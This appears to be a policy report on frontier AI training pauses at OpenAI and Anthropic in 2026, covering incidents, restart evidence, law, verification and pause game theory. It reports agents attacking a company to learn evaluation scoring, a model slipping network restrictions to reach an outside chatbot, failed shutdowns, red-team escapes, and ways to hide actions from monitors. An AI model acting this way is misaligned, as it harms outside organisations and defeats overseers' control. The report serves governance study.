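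METR found in its August investigation that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called this a textbook case of loss of control, because the agents pursued their goal by carrying out an attack that OpenAI did not want. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and those might have prevented the attack, so the incident is weaker evidence about the products customers use. It is still good evidence about what can happen inside AI companies, where, as Transformer points out, models run without guardrails.

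OpenAI first responded by halting frontier models in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI later described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to attack and strengthen their own research environments and to extend monitoring. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it paused some work on that model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

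When OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly so that staff could study how the models behaved and gather "more evidence of alignment" before starting the largest one. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It started the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

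On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model, which was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The direct harm was slight, since the chatbot didn't identify the person and only asked for more information. But OpenAI's new monitoring rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false positive or pause the work, and they took about five times as long.

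OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the two-week stop in August. It said it would resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. OpenAI would not resume any of this work on the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment training.

The press gave two explanations for this pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, links it to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. TechSpot links it to the chatbot incident, citing OpenAI's own report. TechSpot's explanation fits the dates better. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun on 20 September, before the disclosure.

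On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Reuters summary of the Journal's report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. This is the same kind of fault as on 20 September, though there are no published reports that the same model was involved.

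### The evidence for restarting

Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. Its main evidence came from an exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research environments. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made the test harder to pass than if the agents had started from nothing.

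The agents escaped. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also blocked the September route at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough.

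OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. The easy routes are tolerable only if somebody can stop the run promptly, which is what failed in September.

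The exercise was a real test, since it could produce unfavourable results and did. But OpenAI designed it, judged the results and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

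The published evidence is also mostly about containment. It shows that OpenAI made it harder for its models to escape, but provides much less information about whether they had become less inclined to try.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its own pauses

Long before it paused, Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards could not keep up. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic also promised to define the fourth level, including the tests that would warn of it, before training models at the third. It weakened this second promise before it paused. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 with third-level protections, the policy at the time had broad thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning tests. An Anthropic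 spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops alone, a competitor may build a dangerous model just as soon. But developers in a close race are under the most pressure to cut corners, and the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause in that situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

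Five months later, Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after discovering that Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

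CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the pause in external tests of unreleased models lasted "several weeks" and the pause in internal ones was brief. Testing had resumed by 31 August, after Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The classifier addressed the fault that had caused the pause, so it justified restarting better than a general assurance would have. However, Anthropic was still planning METR's independent review when it announced that testing had resumed, so the review could not influence the decision.

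Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January because it had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models and found that it did not yet meet it. No incident prompted the delay, and according to Mathur, Amodei said that nobody at Anthropic had a credible concern that one had occurred. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Over six weeks, 100 people would contribute about 12 person-years of work. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

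Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the condition for a longer delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Because this condition sets no specific test, Anthropic can extend the delay for problems it did not foresee, but no particular result would oblige it to do so.

The table compares the main pauses with the one that the 2023 signatories wanted.

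| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Restart condition | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 (never adopted) | A general judgement about AI progress | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Protocols that make systems safe beyond reasonable doubt | Outside experts, not named |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack, then Astra's cyber capability | Many tool-using research runs, reinforcement learning on the latest models, the largest planned run | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger security, and an unspecified amount of evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
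| OpenAI, September 2026 | Unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | New safeguards | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | A higher standard set by the company | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic |

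The companies' pauses probably happened because they were narrower and shorter than the one proposed in 2023 and had conditions that people could realistically meet.

### Pacing the frontier

On 6 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Jakub Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind*. Exame reports that he asked for "extreme caution" and for voluntary slowdowns until labs had common safety standards. Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised a similar concern and proposed three steps. AI companies would give embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, access to their work similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

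Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two depend on governments and competitors.

Amodei distinguishes pacing from pausing. He still rejects a halt to the whole field, whereas Anthropic's November delay postpones one stage at one company. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

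### Time for safety research

The main argument for a pause is that safety research can catch up while AI capabilities aren't advancing. How far it catches up depends on what the researchers lack. If they lack staff and secure computers, as Anthropic implied in November, a delay helps directly. OpenAI's August pause helped in the same way, because engineers can rebuild a research environment more easily when nobody is training a frontier model in it.

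Researchers who lack an idea will rarely find one in six weeks. Some problems also appear only in more capable models, so researchers might spend a long pause studying the wrong system. I think the case for pausing today still holds, because companies have plenty to learn from existing models. For example, nobody has fully explained why the agents behaved as they did in July. But these limits mean that each extra month of a pause is likely to be less useful than the one before.

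### A burst of progress afterwards

Critics of pauses expect developers to keep buying chips and collecting ideas during a pause, then use them all at once when it ends. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. A developer that trains a new model every three months increases effective compute by a factor of 12^(3/12), or about 1.9, each time. If a six-month pause delays its next model, that model comes nine months after the last one and the factor rises to 12^(9/12), or about 6.4, which is more than the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

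In this example, the pause causes no lasting delay, because the developer ends up with the model it would have had on that date without the pause. People get six months without a more capable model, but then they face a larger jump in capability than testers are used to.

A developer can avoid a sudden jump in effective compute after a six-month pause by restarting in stages, with a test after each doubling. Three tests would cover a 6.4-fold increase. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the jump would be smaller, about 3.7-fold, but the pause would be much harder to enforce because researchers can test ideas on small models.

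OpenAI's experience suggests that ideas accumulate during a pause, since research continued while the company's largest run was on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, during the hold. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Some of those experiments may have been safety work, which was the purpose of the pause, but Fortune's figures don't separate it from other research.

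### Rivals and China

A company that pauses alone gives up part of its lead. Amodei says that a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay erases nearly half of it. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies, and OpenAI's 11 days are 3% to 6%. A six-month pause by every American company would erase at least half of that lead, and perhaps all of it, unless Chinese progress also slowed.

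These figures are a good argument against a long national pause without international agreement, but a poor one against pauses of a few weeks, especially when the alternative is to train a model where it might be stolen. A company could lose its whole lead through such a theft.

Rivals who pause together keep their relative positions, but they may face challenges under competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. In August, their companies both stopped some of their work with no announced agreement, because each had found serious breaches by its own agents. Companies can't rely on such coincidences, which are also a bad way to coordinate because something must first go wrong at each company.

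Without an agreement, each company can make its restraint depend on everyone else's. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches describes this as a pledge that "never has to be kept". The November delay had no such condition.

### The timing of Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that, according to UA.News, raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history. Amodei announced the pretraining delay eleven days later. Tech Trenches argues that the company gained a reputation for restraint while giving up little, since it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing and postponed only a training run that nobody outside the company could see. The week before the announcement, the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause"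 and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). They rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement.

The share price is weak evidence of a motive. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the stock.

The prospectus is better evidence. In it, Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and had listed its safety measures among the things that could slow it relative to competitors. So Anthropic did not invent the delay after the listing to raise its share price, and a false statement in the prospectus would have carried legal risk. But it presented an old decision as part of a new programme.

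A company could postpone a training run both to improve its security and to look responsible. The motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do when a delay is expensive. Delaying a model by six weeks when it has no launch date is much easier than withdrawing one that customers already use.

### Stopping altogether, or not slowing at all

Some people think pacing is far too weak. Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, wants development to stop, and others back a permanent legal ban on superintelligence. Their disagreement with Amodei is partly about how long safety research will take. Suppose dangerous models are two years away at the present pace. If adequate safety methods need three years of work, developing at two-thirds of the present pace would be slow enough. If they need ten years, the pace would have to fall to a fifth. If nobody knows whether such methods are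 possible, no particular pace is slow enough and a stop makes more sense.

Anthropic's current measures make little difference on this scale. If the 14-day wait slows its progress to 97% of the usual pace, two years of progress would take about two years and three weeks, and the pretraining delay would add at most about six more weeks. Critics who want a stop are right that this delay would be too short to solve a safety problem that takes years. But a stop would require almost everyone to comply for as long as the problem lasts.

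Others see no reason to slow down. They argue that the incidents of 2026 were failures of computer security, involving badly configured networks and safeguards switched off for testing. OpenAI needed only 11 days to repair its defences in September. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, so runaway self-improvement may be further off than METR's findings at Anthropic suggest.

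Opponents of a pause can argue that delay would lead to avoidable deaths. If advanced AI would save a million people a year, a six-month pause would mean 500,000 more deaths. But there are about eight billion people, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by just 1 in 16,000 would save as many in expectation, even leaving out future generations. A pause might not lower the chance by that much, though. It might do nothing if rivals ignored it, and it might raise the chance of extinction if it handed the lead to a careless developer.

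The security explanation is the weaker part of this case. Better network controls would have prevented most of the incidents, but the models also took actions nobody had authorised, at both companies and in AISI's tests. OpenAI's decision to retrain the September model from scratch suggests that the company didn't think patches were enough. If a more capable model is better at finding security gaps, a tendency to act without authorisation becomes more dangerous even as network controls improve.

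### What the 2026 pauses changed

The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, so the July and August pauses had not solved the problem. Comparing the two incidents shows more precisely what the pauses had achieved.

In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company for three days, and OpenAI identified them a week after the attack ended. In September its monitors detected an unauthorised connection within 15 minutes. OpenAI extended its monitoring during the August pause, which plausibly explains this large improvement. But two incidents can't show how reliable the monitors are, since the September model may have been easier to detect. After a wider review of past activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which presumably went unnoticed at the time.

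Containment had improved less than OpenAI thought. A model still found a way out, and the agents in the later exercise found several more. The shutdown failed outright. OpenAI could have discovered that problem in August by raising a false alarm on a harmless run and timing the shutdown. Requiring this drill as a condition of restarting would have taken little effort. In November, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI introduced a central system meant to stop any research run within 35 seconds of a decision.

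The pauses therefore seem to have been useful for making repairs, but they gave much less assurance about the models' behaviour. OpenAI had gathered evidence of alignment before restarting its largest run, but within a month one of its models had left its permitted environment and the company had shelved another over its safety results. A developer will need better behavioural tests, and probably much more than two weeks, to establish during a pause that its models are safe.

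The pauses also made it harder for frontier developers to argue, as they could before 2026, that stopping would be ruinous. OpenAI has stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models twice in three months, and Anthropic has postponed its next generation, yet both remain at the front of the industry. OpenAI says it expects to "hit pause" again. Frequent short pauses are a reasonable way to run dangerous research, provided each responds to a smaller failure than the last.

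But the public learned only later that the September pause had ended. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it was confident by 1 October. For the next 22 days, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought training was still on hold.

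## Who can order a stop, and who checks it

When OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, no outside body was responsible for confirming that it had stopped or telling the public that it had resumed. Governments could take on that job with four kinds of power, from weakest to strongest: requiring a company to disclose information, inspecting its models, restricting what it sells, and halting the work itself. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found only a small number of governance frameworks for general-purpose AI, most of them focused on transparency and risk assessment.

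### What the laws allow

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report to the state, but it doesn't let any official keep a model off the market. Section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Section 22757.13 sets the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for incident reports. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The summaries may be the law's best source of early warning, because they cover models that the public hasn't seen.

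New York's RAISE Act, in Article 44-B of the General Business Law, is similar but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that ban in amendments agreed with the governor. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed.

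The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Articles 72 and 73 require post-market monitoring (collecting data on how a product performs after sale) and incident reports, but they apply to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and not to general-purpose models as such.

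Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, which can include access to source code. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

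None of these laws contains a clear power to stop training. Article 93's strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could therefore try to remove GPT-6 Astra from the European market, but it had no obvious power to end the research run in which OpenAI's model got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

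The AI Act's articles don't name the precautionary principle, though the EU's treaties do for environmental policy. The Act reflects the principle most clearly in Article 52, which treats a model above the compute threshold as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, without anyone first having to find evidence of harm. Article 93 is less precautionary, because an evaluation must raise a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk.

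President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it gives the US government no new legal power and no court can enforce it. The accord hasn't removed a problem that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution raised two weeks before the signing. Tabassi warned that independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

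Governments could also slow training indirectly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests regulating AI companies' access to the electricity and water that their data centres need. This would also affect customers, because the same data centres serve them.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. His November essay extends that power to training and internal use. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

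1. Companies would assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. They would share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block both releases and internal training or use.
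3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, possibly a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would fill the gap in existing law. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for each decision to block, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. But a full process could take longer than the training run itself. A law could let the agency halt a run for a few days on preliminary evidence, then require it to justify any extension at a hearing.

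According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would be exempt. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on capability, but that would help only if the agency knew about the company's model.

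Anthropic has also changed its position on state law. In June, it accepted "surgical" preemption in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, meaning that a federal law would displace state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by November Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits.

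### Objections to a regulator that can block

Officials at an agency that can block any frontier model could use that power to punish a critic, protect a favoured company or demand changes to a model's political answers. Courts could review their decisions, but judges may be reluctant to overrule an agency that relies on secret evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks. Amodei's administrative process reduces the risk of such abuse but doesn't remove it. The risk would be smaller if the agency had to publish its criteria in advance and, for each decision, give reasons that an outside scientist could check.

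Amodei's September plan included limits on the rate of progress that leading companies would agree on with government support, including a waiver from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would then control how fast everyone could advance. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the matter, as does Amodei. Limiting the rate of progress tends to preserve companies' current ranking, even if that isn't the intention.

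Compliance costs can also favour large companies. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, they would take 4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% from one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare the smallest developers, but they don't address Gomez's complaint. To address it, public officials would have to set the limits after hearing from both leading and trailing companies.

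Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can satisfy the law with a compliance framework while making its real decisions under its own policy.

Outside reviewers can improve a report. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). But a reviewer who depends on the company for information can still be misled. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts and other material, but METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust. METR didn't think its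 methods would work against a developer trying to deceive it.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. It has argued that light regulation helps innovation and keeps the United States ahead of China. A June 2026 executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models, but did not require approval before release.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote to override. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some might because they have seen the consequences of inaction. Without their votes, a federal power to halt training looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January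 2029.

China's rules, like Europe's, mostly apply when a company offers a model to the public. Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, while Article 2 exempts research and development that hasn't led to a public service. The Chinese government can pressure companies without a specific law, so it may be able to halt a training run more easily than Washington could. Outsiders would find it much harder to know whether it had halted one.

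On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an AI incident-reporting channel with China. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments have agreed to talk, but neither has announced a commitment to slow down.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He would begin with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, and a full pause hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

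He also wants to keep advanced chips from China. According to the Indian Express, he argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. A large lead could persuade Beijing to bargain, but it could also convince Beijing that the limits are meant to keep China behind, which would make it less willing to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

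### What embedded evaluators can see

In September Amodei promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and access mostly comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on these terms.

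NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

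Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are doing something useful but not delivering the full employee-like access they promised.

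Redactions can still weaken a report. They weakened METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic, although METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The study began before the embedded team and under a separate arrangement, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, so it isn't a direct test of that team. Despite the redactions, METR said that Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold, and Anthropic declared five days later that it had. It isn't known whether METR's publication influenced the timing of that declaration.

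Six people can check only a small part of what happens at a frontier company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The first pass of Anthropic's search for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people who each read 200 a day would need about 30 years of working days to read them all.

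Confirming a pause takes much less work. Evaluators can compare records from the software that assigns work to chips with electricity use, and ask engineers privately about their work. They don't need to know a model's architecture to see that a cluster is idle. They would need more information to tell whether a run that the company calls safety research is making the next model more capable. They also can't see data centres the company hasn't disclosed or work it has given to contractors.

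Outsiders with access can find problems that staff have missed. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. But evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access, which makes it harder to tell when they are doing so for a bad reason.

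Embedded evaluators have no power to halt anything. If METR found that a paused run was continuing, it could tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public. A law could require evaluators to tell a regulator as well, without waiting for the company to review their report.

### Audits, chips and electricity

An audit checks a company against a stated standard at particular times. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A limited audit is useful for deciding whether a company has met a restart condition, because the auditor can repeat a test or inspect a repair. It is much less useful for confirming that a company has paused, since the company could stop work before the auditor arrives and resume afterwards. Even if auditors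 arrive unannounced on 5% of days, a company that trains secretly for 30 days has a 21% chance of avoiding every visit.

Monitoring chips and data centres requires less trust in the company. A cluster of 100,000 chips might draw about 140 megawatts, counting cooling and other equipment, so inspectors can find it from electricity records or satellite images. They can't tell from the total power what the chips are doing. Pretraining involves constant heavy traffic between chips, which helps distinguish it from serving customers, but reinforcement learning looks much more like ordinary use.

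*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are used for without monitoring everything they do. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would later hand over records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched those records. If a company secretly used 5% of its chips for training, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

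The method depends on chips that record fingerprints securely and on a complete list of where the chips are. The list would miss smuggled chips and any that a government chose to hide. The method is therefore easier to imagine working within a country that licenses its data centres than between rival countries. Amodei regards verification as the main obstacle to a global pause.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss |
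|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Which runs are active, what staff are working on, whether a repair works | Undisclosed sites, work done by contractors, anything in records they can't open |
| Periodic audits | Whether the company met a standard at the time of the audit | Work that stops for the visit and then resumes |
| Power and satellite monitoring | That a large data centre exists and how heavily it is used | What the chips are computing |
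| Chip fingerprints | Whether sampled chips were training an undeclared model | Chips that aren't on the list, and small runs |

These methods work best together. Power monitoring can reveal a site that a company didn't mention to its evaluators, who can then ask what it is for. The terms of the pause also matter. A halt to all large runs is easier to confirm than a halt to capability research that exempts safety work, because for the first, inspectors need to know only whether the chips are busy.

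### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced, and each must decide whether to pause for six months. Staying level is worth 5 to each. If only one continues, it gains a lead worth 8 and leaves the other with 2. Continuing also risks a disaster that would hurt both. The expected loss to each is 3 if both continue, 2 if only one does, and nothing if both pause. Subtracting these losses gives the following payoffs.

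| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A continues | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by continuing whether B pauses (6 against 5) or continues (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 5 if both paused.

Verification changes the result even without a fine. Suppose A breaks an agreed pause and B finds out after a fraction *x* of the six months, then resumes work for the rest. If payoffs build up evenly over time, A gets:

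6*x* + 2(1 − *x*) = 2 + 4*x*

Cheating gives A more than the 5 it gets from keeping the agreement only if *x* is above 0.75, which means hiding its work for more than four and a half months. Cheating would therefore leave A worse off if embedded evaluators found a secret run within a few weeks. The case for keeping the agreement would be weaker if a short head start gave A a lead that B could never close.

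But verification alone does not start a pause. If A expects B to continue from the first day, A still does better by continuing. A rule that binds both companies and penalizes violations can solve this. Let *q* be the chance of detecting a violation and *F* the penalty. Once *qF* is greater than 1, neither company gains by breaking a pause that the other is keeping. Once *qF* is greater than 2, pausing is the better choice whatever the other does. To pass this second threshold, a penalty of 4 would need a detection rate above 50%, and a penalty of 20 one above 10%.

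SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly affect this choice. The AI Act's maximum, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, a large sum but possibly less than the value of a lead. An agency that could halt a secret run would deter a company more, because the company would lose the lead itself.

The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the companies think AI is. If the expected loss were 4 if one company continued and 5 if both did, a company would get 4 by breaking the pause and 5 by keeping it. Neither would want to cheat, so each would need only good evidence that the other had stopped. People who think the danger is smaller will put more weight on penalties.

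A pause required by law would also be easier to defend under competition rules than one that rivals agreed among themselves. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, which is true of measures it takes alone. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants would need government support.

Neither an agreement nor an American law would bind a Chinese developer. If one caught up during the pause and this reduced the payoff from pausing together by 4, to 1 each, A and B would be better off continuing, provided that continuing avoided the loss. If their lead was large enough that the delay reduced the payoff by only 1, to 4 each, pausing together would still be the better choice.

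## Moratoria in biology and climate engineering

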